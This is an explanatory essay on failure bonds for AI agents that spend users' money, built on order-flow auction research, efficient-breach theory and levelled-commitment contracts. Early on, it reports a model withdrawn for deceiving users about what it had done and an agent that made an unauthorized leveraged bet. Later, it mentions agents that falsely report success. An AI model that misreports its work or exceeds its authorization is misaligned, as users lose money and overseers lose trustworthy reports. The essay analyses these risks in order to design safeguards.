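# Failure Bonds for AI Agents That Execute Transactions: What Order-Flow Auctions Teach and Where the Analogy Fails

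## What is a failure bond, and when would a user want one?

An AI agent that buys, sells or books something for a person usually promises a result before it acts, and it acts on websites and markets that the person is not watching. It can then fall short because prices move, seats sell out, or it misreads an instruction. A failure bond is a sum of money that the firm running the agent locks up before the task starts. The firm gets the money back if the agent delivers, and loses some or all of it if the agent tries but falls short. The most developed version comes from blockchain trading, where firms compete to carry out users' trades and sometimes fail to complete the trades they win.

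Agents already spend their users' money. Dots, OpenAI's assistant in ChatGPT, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts its user connects. It previously required a $100 plan, but in December 2026 OpenAI opened it to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta plans to fund its competing assistant, Muse, with a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI scrapped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. OpenAI launched Dots on a different model, but the episode is relevant to any scheme that relies on an agent's own report of whether it delivered.

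*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars by the end of the day. The agent misreads the parameters, makes an unauthorized leveraged bet, and loses the money. Lichtenberg says that, for now, nobody has to pay it back. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the usual arrangement as one in which the user pays the service fee up front and then bears any remaining execution risk.

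### The parties and the machinery

The principal is the user who wants the transaction done, the agent is the AI system that acts for the principal, and the operator is the person or firm that runs the agent and can post money for it. Economists have long studied what goes wrong when one party acts for another but has motives of its own. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies this "principal-agent problem" to AI. According to the paper, most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but a badly specified objective can still lead an agent away from its user's intent. A failure bond depends on the outcome, so the operator pays the same amount whether the cause was bad faith, a misread instruction or bad luck, and nobody has to determine which it was.

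Escrow is money that a third party or a program holds until stated conditions are met. Neither side can withdraw it alone. A bond is money that the operator places in escrow as security for its own performance. Slashing means taking all or part of that money after a person or program establishes that the operator failed.

On a blockchain (a transaction record that many computers keep in identical copies), the escrow holder is typically a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and moves money according to its code. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes the smart contract as agreement, escrow agent and court in one. That is accurate as long as the code can check the facts in dispute. It can check how many tokens arrived in an account, for example, but not whether a hotel room was quiet.

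A blockchain measures and limits computation in units called gas, and whoever sends an operation pays for the gas it uses, even if the operation fails. A failed operation can also revert. *EIP-140* (Beregszaszi and Mushegian, 2017), the proposal for Ethereum's revert instruction, specifies that execution stops and the blockchain rolls back every change made so far. A trade that reverts therefore leaves the user with what they held before, minus the fee, but airlines and suppliers offer no equivalent instruction for undoing a failed transaction.

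In an order-flow auction, firms called solvers bid for the right to carry out a user's blockchain trade. CoW Protocol and UniswapX are two of the live venues. The user signs a desired outcome and leaves the route open, and the winning solver finds the other side of the trade, often from its own inventory (Zhang 2026, *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*). The signed outcome is a condition that code can test, for instance that at most a set amount of one token may leave the user's account in return for a set amount of another.

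The winning solver often executes some time after the auction closes, and in the meantime it can back out of a bid it no longer likes. *Using "Failure Costs" to Guarantee Execution Quality* (Watts, Sinesi and Greene, 2025) proposes a penalty for solvers that get their chance to execute and then do not pay their bid or fill the order. A solver that loses because a higher bid succeeded owes nothing. The size of the penalty depends on the bid and on the share of computing capacity the solver had reserved.

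That last rule also applies to agents, so an operator whose agent declines a task or loses it to a competitor should forfeit nothing. In the design of Watts and colleagues, the solver's operation is already inside the transaction, and the blockchain runs it when its turn comes. An AI agent, however, can accept a flight booking and never start it. For the bond to cover that case, the agreement has to count an accepted task that isn't done by its deadline as a failed attempt.

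### How a bond differs from its neighbours

People often confuse failure bonds with four other arrangements that also attach a cost to failure. They differ in who loses what, and when.

| Arrangement | Who loses | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure bond | Operator | Its own locked money | After a finding that the agent attempted the task and did not deliver |
| Withheld fee | Operator | Payment for this task | At settlement |
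| Reputation score | Operator | Future business under the same name | Later, as other users learn of the failure |
| Insurance | Insurer | The payout, up to the policy limit | After a valid claim |
| Validator slashing | Validator | Part or all of its stake | After proof of a forbidden signature |

Withholding the fee is the simplest of these, and order-flow auctions use a version of it. Zhang notes that since August 2025, CoW Protocol has paid solvers for their quotes only when the trade they then execute matches or beats the quoted price. But the fee can be much smaller than the user's loss. Suppose an agent charges $15 to book a flight and its failure forces the user to pay $250 more for another ticket. The user keeps the $15 but is still $235 worse off than if the agent had succeeded, while the operator has lost only a fee it had not yet earned.

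Hua and colleagues consider fee escrow sufficient for "fee-only" tasks, such as producing a slide deck, and want further protection where the agent must handle the user's funds before anyone can check the result. But a user can lose far more than the fee even when the agent never handles their funds. Hua and colleagues classify tax filing as fee-only, for example, yet they list penalties, audits and legal disputes among the consequences of a bad filing.

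A reputation score deters misbehavior by putting future business at risk. According to Watts and colleagues, UniswapX limits how often a participant may cancel and excludes those who exceed the limit. This deters a firm that expects to stay, wants the business and cannot easily change its name. Where anyone may join, an excluded participant can return under a new identity, and even an established firm may decide that breaking one large promise is worth a small loss of reputation. Xu suggests that agents without assets could stake their reputation as collateral, but the principal would still receive nothing when that collateral is lost.

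Insurance does pay the principal, but the money comes from an underwriter, which estimates how likely and how large a loss is and charges a premium that covers the expected loss plus its own costs and profit. The operator whose agent failed may lose nothing that day, though its next premium may rise. Insurance therefore mainly compensates users, while a bond mainly disciplines operators and compensates users only if its rules send the forfeited money to the principal. The two can also be combined. In an example from Hua and colleagues, a $10 currency exchange carries a premium of 20 cents, and the underwriter requires the agent's side to lock $1 of collateral. A "performance bond" in construction is closer to insurance than its name suggests, because it leaves the remaining risk with an insurer or surety company, a third party that backs the contractor.

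Validator slashing has little in common with failure bonds beyond a shared term. Validators are participants who deposit ether, Ethereum's currency, to propose and check new blocks of transactions. Ethereum's documentation, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, lists three grounds for slashing, each of which leaves signed evidence: signing two different blocks for the same time slot, voting for two candidates for the same block, and voting in a way that contradicts the validator's own earlier vote about the chain's history. For a validator with 32 ether at stake, the network burns 0.0078125 ether at once and removes the validator over 36 days. At the midpoint it imposes a further penalty, which grows with the number of other validators slashed around the same time and can consume the whole stake. Burning destroys the money, so no injured party receives it, although the validator who includes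 the evidence in a block earns a reward. A validator that fails to propose a block when its turn comes is not penalized, but it misses the payment for proposing one.

A failure bond has almost the opposite trigger. The operator forfeits it if the agent doesn't deliver, even if the agent broke no rule, and keeps it if the agent delivers, however clumsily. This is why we can learn little from the long experience with validator slashing about whether bonds would work for agents. It is easy to prove that someone signed two contradictory messages, but it can be very hard to prove that a service fell short of a promise.

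### Three tasks

The difficulty depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list features that affect it, including verifiability (how much effort it takes to check the result), reversibility (whether the effects can be undone) and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference). Three examples differ on all of these.

In Task A, the principal wants to sell 10 ether (ETH), and the agent promises $30,000 within a minute. A smart contract can check the amount and the deadline, and if the money does not arrive, the trade can revert and leave the principal with the ETH. The harm then comes from any fall in the market price. If ETH has dropped from $3,000 to $2,970, the same sale brings $29,700, so the failure has cost the principal $300 plus any fees.

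**Task B: a flight.** The agent undertakes to book a flight by Friday, for at most $600, that meets five stated conditions, for example the right route, the right date, no stops, a checked bag and free cancellation. A miss costs the principal an extra $250, because a replacement bought late is more expensive. Such requests are realistic, since OpenAI says that Dots can make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The booking confirmation shows whether most of the conditions were met, but not necessarily all, because an airline may call a fare refundable and pay the refund in vouchers. If the booking is wrong, the card has already been charged, and cancelling may cost money.

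**Task C: a contract.** The agent negotiates a one-year, $50,000 contract with a supplier on the best available terms. Everyone can read the terms it obtained, but they don't show what a better negotiator would have obtained. The supplier's quality becomes clear only months later, and late deliveries may then be the fault of the supplier, the agent for choosing badly, or neither. The $50,000 is also a poor measure of the harm, since a mediocre contract still delivers something.

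A principal has most reason to want a bond when failure would cost much more than the fee, when watching the agent is impractical, and when the operator has little reputation to lose. An agent that might order the wrong brand of coffee does not need one. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "complexity floor", below which negotiating, contracting and verifying cost more than the task is worth. The same limit applies to bonds, since someone has to lock up the money and judge the result. Task A passes this test easily because code does the judging. Task C has the largest sum at stake and the weakest means of judging the result, so the principals who would most like a guarantee may be the ones for whom it is hardest to write.

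### What a bond needs in order to work

The bond must be large enough that the operator loses more by failing than it gains. Suppose the solver in task A would have to cover the $300 shortfall with its own money to keep its promise. A $50 bond would not deter it from failing, because it would lose $50 and save $300. A much larger bond would, but money in escrow can't be used for anything else, and an operator with a hundred open tasks needs a hundred bonds. Small operators may drop out or charge more.

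A failure bond needs **a reliable finding of failure**. Someone has to determine whether the agent delivered, without relying on the agent's own report and at a cost that makes sense for the sum involved. If real failures often pass as successes, the operator has less reason to fear losing the bond. If successful deliveries often count as failures, honest operators will lose money despite delivering, and leave. In task A, the blockchain provides this finding at almost no cost. In task C, even a million-dollar bond would achieve little unless someone could show that better terms had been available.

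**A party that feels the loss.** Xu observes that an agent cannot be shamed into compliance, imprisoned or meaningfully fined, and takes this as a reason to give agents their own wallets and let smart contracts enforce their agreements. But taking money from an agent's wallet disciplines the agent only if the loss changes how it behaves, and a smart contract doesn't ensure that. The operator is the more natural target because it picks the model, decides which tasks to accept, and can spend money on checks before the agent acts. But if the operator funded the bond with a deposit from the principal, slashing it only returns the principal's own money.

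## Why does a promise without a penalty act as a free option?

In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now, called the strike price. Buyers normally pay for an option up front because being able to wait before deciding is valuable. An operator that can break its promise without penalty can also wait before deciding whether to deliver, but it pays nothing for that right, so economists call such a promise a free option.

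Task A, the sale of 10 ETH, shows how much this option is worth. Suppose that when the solver has to act, the ETH will be worth either $30,300 or $29,700, with equal probability. A solver that must deliver can promise $30,000 and break even on average. A solver that may walk away takes the $300 gain in the good case and avoids the $300 loss in the bad one, so the same promise earns it $150 on average. If several solvers compete for the order, they will give up that profit by promising more. Without a penalty, promises rise towards $30,300, and the winner delivers at best half the time. With a $50 penalty, the winning promise is $30,250, because the solver then gains $50 when the price rises and forfeits $50 when it falls. The principal sees an offer above $30,000 but has only an even chance of receiving it. A penalty above $300 brings the promise back down to $30,000, and the solver delivers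 every time.

### Resnick's auction model

Resnick (2023) analyzed this for order-flow auctions. A user offers to sell an asset at a strike price K, and bidders compete for the right to fill the order. After the auction closes, everyone learns the market price S, and the winner decides whether to execute. If it executes, it pays K plus its bid b for an asset worth S, so it gains S − K − b. Resnick assumes that bidders compete until the winner's expected profit is zero.

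Suppose the winner of an auction owes its bid b only if it executes. It will execute when S − K is greater than b, and otherwise it loses nothing. Because the winner can't lose money, a rival can bid slightly more and still expect to gain, as long as some possible price would leave a profit. Bidding stops only when b equals the largest possible value of S − K. At that bid the probability of execution is zero, so revenue is zero too.

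If the winner pays up front, the bid is already spent when S becomes known. Executing is then worthwhile whenever S is above K, whether the winner bid $1 or $100, and competition brings bids to the option's expected value. In Resnick's terms, a bid due only on execution sets the option's strike price, and an upfront bid is the premium.

Firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks can hold a similar option if they are allowed to commit to a block and later withhold it, but the problem is older than blockchains. *The Value of Information in Auctions with Default Risk* (Lamping, 2007) reviews the earlier economics. Spulber showed in 1990 that if the penalty for default is low enough, everyone bids the highest possible value and then defaults unless the actual value turns out to be that high. Other studies it reviews found that bidders who face a lower penalty than their rivals bid more aggressively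 and default more often. A market for AI agents that accepted smaller bonds from some operators could therefore steer business towards the ones most likely to default.

*Renewable auctions* (Matthäus, Schwenen and Wozabal, 2021) analyses a real example, Germany's August 2017 auction of subsidies for onshore wind farms that winners could build but did not have to. Non-commercial groups had to deposit only €15,000 per megawatt, half the commercial rate, and had 4.5 years to build instead of 2.5. They made up 99% of the winners. About three years later, before the deadline had passed, developers had built 15 of the 67 projects, which made up 5% of the capacity. In the paper's simulations, applying the commercial deposit and deadline to everyone raised the expected completion rate from 49% to 65%. It also raised the average price by about €2.50 per megawatt-hour, compared with a highest winning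 price of about €43 in the actual auction. The simulations changed the deposit and the deadline together, so they don't isolate the deposit's effect.

Resnick's collapse to zero is an extreme case that depends on bidders competing away all their profit. The dissertation *Common value auctions with default* also finds that bidders bid more aggressively when they may default, but in its two-bidder model this can raise the auctioneer's expected revenue. Lamping also cites work by Harstad and Rothkopf in which bidders bid less aggressively when the penalty is low, because they hope to get the contract more cheaply in a later renegotiation. Inflated promises are therefore a risk mainly where many operators compete and the terms are final.

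### How much a partial penalty helps

Resnick also considers a mixture in which the winner pays a share α of its bid b whatever happens and the rest only if it executes. The winner therefore pays b if it executes and αb if it does not. A failure bond that makes the winner forfeit αb on failure has the same effect.

Suppose S is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and K is 0.5. Resnick's closed-form solution for this case is wrong because it leaves the price out of an integral that should average it. The formula therefore gives a bid of 0.25 at α = 1, where Resnick's own theorem gives 0.125. The figures below are recalculated from the same zero-profit condition and don't appear in Resnick's paper.

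The winner executes when S is greater than 0.5 + (1 − α)b. The probability of this is 0.5 − (1 − α)b, and the average gain in those cases is half that number. Multiplying the two gives the value of being allowed to choose, which under zero profit must equal the unconditional payment:

αb = (0.5 − (1 − α)b)² / 2

Solving for b gives:

- winning bid: 1 / (2(1 + √α)²)
- probability of execution: √α / (1 + √α)
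- expected revenue: √α / (2(1 + √α)²)

| Share α forfeited on failure | Winning bid | Penalty | Probability of execution | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.413 | 0.004 | 0.091 | 0.041 |
| 0.25 | 0.222 | 0.056 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 0.111 |

Even small penalties have a large effect. A penalty of 1% of the bid raises the probability of execution from zero to 9%, and a penalty of 25% (α = 0.25) raises it to 1/3, compared with 1/2 when the winner pays the full bid up front. Revenue with the 25% penalty is 0.111 out of a possible 0.125, but a third of it comes from forfeited penalties, so an auction that burned them would collect only 0.074.

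Even full upfront payment leaves half the orders unfilled, because half the time the asset is worth less than the strike price. The last row goes beyond Resnick's range, which ends at α = 1. If the penalty is four times the bid, the winner executes two-thirds of the time, sometimes at a loss. Bidders expect those losses and bid less, so revenue falls again.

Revenue doesn't fully measure what the user gets. If the user receives all the payments and values the asset at its market price, the trade only moves money between the user and the winner. The winner breaks even at every α, so the user does too. Without a penalty, the user's loss is the completed sale. Its value depends on why the user wanted to sell, perhaps to pay a bill that day, and the model doesn't include such reasons.

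### The delivery rule

All of these cases follow from the rule that a self-interested operator delivers when the loss from delivering is smaller than the penalty for failing. The loss is what the operator spends to finish the job plus any other income it gives up, minus the fee it earns by delivering. The rule assumes that someone always detects a failure. Reputational damage adds to the penalty, as Resnick also treats it, but such damage is hard to set at the right level.

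In task B, suppose the cheapest suitable fare rises to $640 after the agent has promised to pay at most $600. The operator could keep the promise by adding $40 of its own money, which would leave it with a $25 loss after it collects its $15 fee. It would rather forfeit a $20 bond than take that loss, but it would take the loss to keep a $250 bond.

A fixed bond therefore prevents only those failures that would save the operator less than the bond. In task A, the solver gains most from walking away when the price has fallen furthest, which is also when the principal is left worst off.

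### When failure is the better outcome

The penalty should not always be large enough to force delivery. Suppose the only ticket left that meets all five conditions in task B costs $1,000. The operator would have to add $400 to keep its promise. If it failed, a late replacement would cost the principal an extra $250. A $1,000 bond would lead the operator to spend $400 to prevent a $250 loss. With a $250 bond payable to the principal, the operator would forfeit the bond instead, which would cover the principal's extra cost and save the two parties a combined $150.

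Legal scholars call this efficient breach. *Efficient Breach* (Klass, 2014) begins with Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in 1897 that a contractual duty amounts to a prediction that you will pay damages if you don't perform. *The Efficient Performance Hypothesis* (Brooks, 2006) calls this view an "option theory of contract". From the 1970s, economically minded scholars used a similar idea to defend expectation damages, which leave the injured party as well off as performance would have.

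In Klass's example, a seller agrees to make goods for $10 a unit, expecting them to cost $8, and the buyer expects to earn $2 a unit from them. If the seller's cost rises to $11, it would lose $1 a unit by delivering and owe the buyer $2 a unit by refusing, so it delivers. If the cost rises to $13, delivering would lose $3 a unit, so the seller pays the $2 instead. Making the goods for $13 would waste money because they are worth at most $12 to the buyer. The example applies the delivery rule with a penalty equal to the buyer's loss.

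Klass reports that few economically oriented scholars still defend the simple theory. It assumes that a seller knows what its breach will cost the buyer, which is rarely true, and it largely ignores the cost of collecting damages. *A Critique of the Efficient Performance Hypothesis* (2007) also summarizes a moral objection, that people who make a promise give up the right to choose not to keep it. Parties who can talk to each other may not need a preset price for breach, because the seller can offer to pay the buyer to release it. An AI agent could similarly ask the principal to accept a flight with one stop. If the principal answers in time, that is cheaper than a $400 top-up or a forfeited bond.

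The argument for tolerating failure is much weaker in task A. A solver that abandons the trade because ETH has fallen saves no resources, except perhaps some gas. It only shifts a $300 loss that it had agreed to bear onto the principal. This resembles what Klass calls opportunistic breach, in which one side wants the benefit of the bargain without its cost, and efficient-breach theory doesn't justify it. A high penalty therefore does less harm in task A than in task B, where delivery can consume more resources than it is worth.

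### Paying to leave a deal

Researchers formalised this idea for software agents long before language models. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) analysed contracts that either party may leave by paying the other a price set in the contract. They called these levelled-commitment contracts because a higher exit price means a stronger commitment.

In one of their examples, a buyer of a service will later find an alternative supplier at a price between 0 and 100, averaging 50. The provider will later find alternative work paying between 0 and 110, averaging 55. No binding contract can suit both, because the provider wants at least 55 and the buyer will pay at most 50. But both gain from a contract at 52.5 that the buyer can leave by paying a penalty of 30 and the provider by paying 20. The buyer's expected cost falls from 50 to about 46, and the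 provider's expected income rises from 55 to about 62, because each can still accept an unusually good alternative.

The parties sometimes stay in a contract when ending it would make them better off in total. If the provider considered only its own exit price, it would leave for any offer above 72.5. In equilibrium it leaves only for offers above about 87, because the buyer might leave instead and pay the provider 30. Sandholm and Lesser prove that levelled commitment can still make deals possible where no binding contract would work.

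They list several reasons why an agent might want to leave, including better offers, broken equipment and a more careful calculation made after winning the job. The last reason fits AI agents well, since an agent may accept a task after a quick estimate and find out ten minutes later that the airline's website requires a phone call. With an exit price, the operator can pay and return the task while the principal still has time to book elsewhere.

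Leaving in this way requires no investigation, because the departing party announces its exit and pays. An AI agent that fails silently, or reports a success that didn't happen, doesn't announce anything. Operators will pay an exit price only if it is lower than what they expect to lose by staying quiet. A bond for AI agents could therefore charge less for an early, honest withdrawal than for a failure that the principal discovers. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), a proposed contract protocol for AI agents, describes its bonds as a generalization of levelled-commitment penalties.

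### What the option contains in tasks A and B

In task A, the option's value comes almost entirely from price movements and depends on how long the solver can wait. Matthäus and colleagues prove a similar result for wind farms, where a longer construction period makes the option more valuable. A one-minute deadline leaves little time for prices to move, though a sharp fall can still exceed a small bond.

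Task B runs until Friday, so the operator has more to gain from waiting. Fares may rise above the limit, or better-paid work may arrive. For example, if the operator has only a few people to review bookings, and a client offers $60 for the slot that would have gone to a $15 booking, delivering the cheaper booking costs the operator $45 in lost income. The operator can also save on computing by using a weaker model or stopping the search early.

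Saving on computing differs from walking away because the operator decides to do it before knowing whether the task will succeed. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model an operator that secretly chooses both a language model and how much text to let it generate, in return for a share of the result's value. Below a certain share, the operator's best choice is to spend nothing. In some cases, a higher share also makes it worth switching to a more capable and expensive model. Saig (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, notes that providers have an incentive to secretly substitute cheaper models, and that users can hardly detect this from the responses alone.

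A bond can change this choice even though nobody decides to fail. Suppose a second check of the booking costs $2 and reduces the probability of failure from 10% to 5%. If the operator stands to lose only its $15 fee, the check saves it 75 cents on average, so it will skip the check. With a bond of more than $25, the operator has over $40 at stake, so the check saves it more than $2 on average and is worth running.

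### Failures that nobody chose

Some failures involve no decision that a penalty could change. The last seat may sell while the agent is filling in the form, or the airline's website may go down until Saturday. An agent may also unintentionally misread "Friday" as the travel date when it was the booking deadline, but a bond can still make that error less common because the operator might have caught it with a check like the one above.

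Resnick extends the model to include a chance that execution fails regardless of what the winner wants. The main results still hold as long as the winner has a choice in some cases, but bidders have to account for penalties they can't avoid. In the uniform example with full upfront payment, if a fifth of orders fail for outside reasons, the winning bid falls from 0.125 to 0.1. Similarly, if 5% of an operator's bookings in task B fail through no fault of its own and each failure costs it a $250 bond, it has to charge about $12.50 more per booking, so the principal is paying for something close to insurance.

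Penalties can help principals choose between operators even when the operators cannot prevent defaults. Lamping models bidders who cannot influence whether they default but know their own risk. Suppose a contract is worth $100 to whoever wins it, and the penalty for default is $20. A bidder that delivers 95% of the time can bid up to $99, and one that delivers 80% of the time only $96, so the reliable bidder wins. In Lamping's model even a tiny penalty is enough, because the bidders are otherwise identical. AI operators also differ in their costs, so a small bond would not stop a low-cost, unreliable operator from outbidding a careful one. The penalty also favors reliable operators only if operators know how often their agents fail, which they may not know for a newly released model.

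## How does the failure-cost auction compute and collect its penalty?

Whoever sets a fixed bond must choose its size before knowing how much a failure will cost the user. Watts and colleagues at the blockchain company FastLane Labs reduce this problem by keeping the lower bidders as backups. If the highest bidder fails, the next-highest bidder tries immediately, and the one that failed owes a share of the difference between their bids. They call this charge the failure cost.

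The proposal extends Atlas, an auction system built by FastLane. The user signs an order, and each solver sends a bid along with a program that is supposed to fill the order and pay the bid. An auctioneer sorts the bids from high to low and puts the order and the solvers' programs into a single blockchain transaction. The blockchain runs the programs one at a time, starting with the highest bidder's. If a program doesn't fill the order or pay its bid, the blockchain reverses its effects and runs the next one. The first success ends the auction, and the remaining solvers owe nothing.

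Only a limited number of programs fit, because the transaction has a gas limit. The user's own operation takes some of the gas, and the solvers share the rest. Each solver reserves its part in advance, and that reservation determines how much of the penalty it bears:

- If a lower bidder succeeds: failure cost = (own bid − successful bid) × own share of the solvers' gas
- If nobody succeeds: failure cost = own bid × own share of the solvers' gas

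A failed solver also pays for the gas it used. The failure costs go to the same beneficiary as the winning bid, usually the user.

Suppose three solvers bid $100, $90 and $80 and reserve 40%, 40% and 20% of the gas. Leaving gas fees aside, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | First solver pays | Second solver pays | Third solver pays | User receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First succeeds | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
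| First fails, second succeeds | $4 | $90 | $0 | $94 |
| First two fail, third succeeds | $8 | $4 | $80 | $92 |
| All fail | $40 | $36 | $16 | $92 |

After the first solver fails, it owes $4 if the second delivers and $40 if nobody does, so it is better off if the second succeeds.

The $4 penalty also leaves the user $6 short. The user expected $100 and the replacement paid $90, so expectation damages would be $10, but multiplying by the gas share cuts this to $4.

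These figures make sense if the bid is an extra payment for the right to fill the order, such as the amount by which a solver beats the user's minimum price. If every solver fails, the user then receives $92 and keeps the asset they wanted to sell. But Watts and colleagues later compare the bid with the full value of an asset, $3,500 in their numerical example. If the bid were the full price, a user whose sale failed would keep the asset and could also collect most of its price. Their formula for the user's payoff omits the asset, so it doesn't show this problem.

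### Spoof bids

The failure cost is mainly meant to stop spoof bidding, an attack on auctions that anyone may join. A spoof bid is a high bid that its sender doesn't intend to honour. It uses up gas that genuine solvers need, so their programs never run and the user receives nothing. The attacker can then collect whatever value the user's operation leaves open to other traders.

Suppose that value is $95, the genuine bids are $90 and $80, and using up all the solvers' gas costs $1. If solvers pay only for gas when their bids fail, the attacker spends $1 to gain $95. A solver can't change a bid it has submitted, but it can easily make the bid fail by flipping an off switch in its own program or moving money that the program needs.

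With the failure cost, the attacker has to bid more than $90 to get ahead of the genuine solvers. If it reserves all the gas and fails, it owes its whole bid, and the user receives more than the best genuine offer. The formula guarantees only that the attacker's cost exceeds the highest bid it blocks, although Watts and colleagues write that it exceeds the combined bids of the blocked solvers. Here, a bid of $91 can block bids that add up to $170.

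The attacker doesn't need to reserve all the gas, only enough to leave less than the smallest rival needs. If the two genuine solvers need 40% and 20% of the gas, reserving slightly more than 80% shuts out both. The attack then costs about $72 plus gas, compared with at least $90 for winning honestly, so an attacker that can collect the same $95 either way would still prefer to attack. The discount equals the smallest rival's share of the gas, so it shrinks when the blockchain has more capacity.

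### Collecting the money

A solver that expects to fail could empty its account just before the penalty falls due. Watts and colleagues therefore require it to hold enough money in escrow for the worst case on every bid whose outcome is still unknown:

required escrow ≥ sum over pending bids of (bid × gas share + maximum gas fee)

In the example, the first solver needs $40 in escrow plus its gas fee, although it will probably owe much less. The auctioneer can't tell in advance who will fail, so every solver has to escrow enough to cover the case in which nobody succeeds.

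Solvers bid on many orders at once, and without further checks one deposit could back every bid. To prevent this, the auctioneer keeps a running total of what each solver could owe on its pending bids. If a solver has $100 in escrow and two pending bids that could each cost it $40, the auctioneer has to turn down a third $40 bid until one of the others settles. Each deposit is also assigned to a particular auctioneer, so the solver can't pledge the same money elsewhere. An operator whose AI agents work on a hundred bookings at once would need to keep a similar total, though a booking may stay open for days.

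The auctioneer reads the escrow balances before the auction starts, so when bidding closes it can tell the user the minimum they will receive without waiting for the blockchain. Watts and colleagues estimate that a user could see this minimum about 400 milliseconds after placing an order, if the auction lasts 300 milliseconds and messages take 50 milliseconds each way.

In the example, the guaranteed minimum is $92, the sum of the three worst-case penalties. Watts and colleagues describe it as a gas-weighted average of the bids, which is correct only if the solvers have reserved all the available gas. If two solvers each bid $100 and each reserve 10% of it, the auctioneer is guaranteed only $20. The guarantee covers a payment, and the trade may still not happen.

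### Two problems in the bidding analysis

Watts and colleagues also try to predict how much solvers will bid. In their simplest model, n solvers each value the order at v, fail with probability q, and bid b. Watts and colleagues look for the value of b at which a solver gains nothing by offering slightly more. The corrections below are calculated from the model's own assumptions and don't appear in their paper.

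When all bids are equal, a solver is equally likely to land in any of the n places in the queue, so its expected payoff is the average over those places. The paper's appendix adds up the payoffs for all n places but doesn't divide by n. The result, v(1 − qⁿ) − b, is what the whole group expects to earn, and the paper treats it as the payoff of one solver. A solver that raises its bid slightly moves to the front and expects (1 − q)(v − b) − qⁿb/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the published formula:

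b = v × n(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) / (n − qⁿ⁻¹)

With three solvers, a value of $100 and a 50% chance of failure, the formula gives a bid of $81.82. At that bid the group expects to earn $5.68, or $1.89 per solver. But a solver that raised its bid by one cent would expect to earn about $5.68 alone, so it would have an incentive to bid more than $81.82.

After the division by n, the two payoffs are equal only when b = v. At that bid, a solver gains nothing by delivering and still owes a penalty if everyone fails, so each solver expects to lose qⁿv/n, or $4.17 in this example. At any bid below v, a solver gains by raising its bid, and at v or above it would do better to stay out. The model therefore has no equilibrium in which all solvers take part and bid the same amount. The error matters less when failures are rare. With a 10% chance of failure, the published formula gives $99.33, and the expected loss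 at a bid of $100 is about three cents per solver.

The second problem is that Watts and colleagues leave the penalty out of the solver's decision whether to deliver. They extend the model to let the order's value change after bidding, and assume that a solver cancels whenever the value falls below its bid. They argue that the bid already takes the expected penalty into account. But the bid is fixed by the time the solver decides, so the solver should deliver as long as the value is above the bid minus the penalty. This is the delivery rule from the previous section, and it also holds in Resnick's model.

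In the three-solver example, suppose everyone learns that the order is now worth only $70. Under the paper's rule, all three solvers cancel. But if the first two have failed, the third would lose $10 by delivering and $16 by failing, so it delivers. If the second expects this, it fails and pays $4 rather than lose $20 by delivering, and the first fails and pays $8 rather than lose $30. The third solver therefore fills the order at a loss.

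The paper's numerical results use the mistaken threshold. They show solvers bidding above v, and bidding higher still when prices are more volatile or more solvers take part. A solver whose penalty is limited holds part of a free option, so bids above v are plausible, but the reported size of the effect is unreliable.

### Why more solvers may not help

The model assumes that solvers fail independently. Watts and colleagues call this a strong assumption and acknowledge that solvers' valuations are closely related in practice. If three solvers each fail on 10% of orders independently, all three fail on one order in a thousand. If the same market drops cause all their failures, all three fail on one order in ten. The guaranteed minimum holds in both cases because the money is in escrow, but the user's trade is less likely to go through in the second.

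The assumption matters most for their claim that auctions improve as blockchains gain capacity. In one of their examples, a solver bids $100 and reserves 100,000 units of gas. Its largest possible penalty is $10 if the solvers share a million units, and $1 if they share ten million. With more capacity, more solvers also fit into the transaction, which makes it more likely that one succeeds and reduces the penalty for the rest. They prove that, under their assumptions, the expected failure cost approaches zero as capacity grows. They see this as an advantage because solvers need less money in escrow.

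But a smaller penalty also gives each solver less reason to deliver. Suppose 100 solvers each bid $100 and reserve 1% of the gas, and the order's value then drops to $98. Delivering would cost a solver $2 and failing at most $1, so each one fails. Together they pay $100 to avoid a $2 loss. If one had delivered, the other 99 would have owed nothing, but no solver has a reason to be the one that delivers. The user receives the $100, but the order goes unfilled. That may suit a user who wanted money, but one who needed the trade completed that day might have been better off with a single solver and a $10 penalty.

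### What the live version of Atlas charges

Chainlink, which supplies blockchain programs with outside data such as market prices, acquired Atlas in January 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Decentralized Oracle Network Provider Chainlink Acquires Atlas by FastLane* (2026). NFTgators' *Chainlink Boosts Revenue for DeFi with the Acquisition of Atlas by FastLane* reports that key Atlas staff moved to Chainlink and that the system now exclusively supports a Chainlink service called Smart Value Recapture.

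That service auctions opportunities created by loans. When a borrower's collateral loses too much value, lending programs let outsiders repay the debt and take the collateral at a discount. A new price report can make many loans eligible for this at once, and solvers bid for the right to act immediately after it. Chainlink (2026) reports that the service had collected $18.3 million by the end of March 2026, including $8.3 million in the first three months of that year. These totals include Ethereum, where the service uses a different auction system.

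The live version of Atlas, 1.6.4, doesn't charge the failure cost. Its source code is published on HyperEVMScan, a public record of activity on one of the blockchains where Chainlink introduced the service. When a solver fails through its own fault, the contract charges it for gas plus surcharges, regardless of the size of its bid. The escrow check covers only gas. Chainlink's *SVR Searcher Onboarding* lists the same version as live on seven networks and describes the same basic rule. It recommends a deposit of 0.1 ETH on several of those networks.

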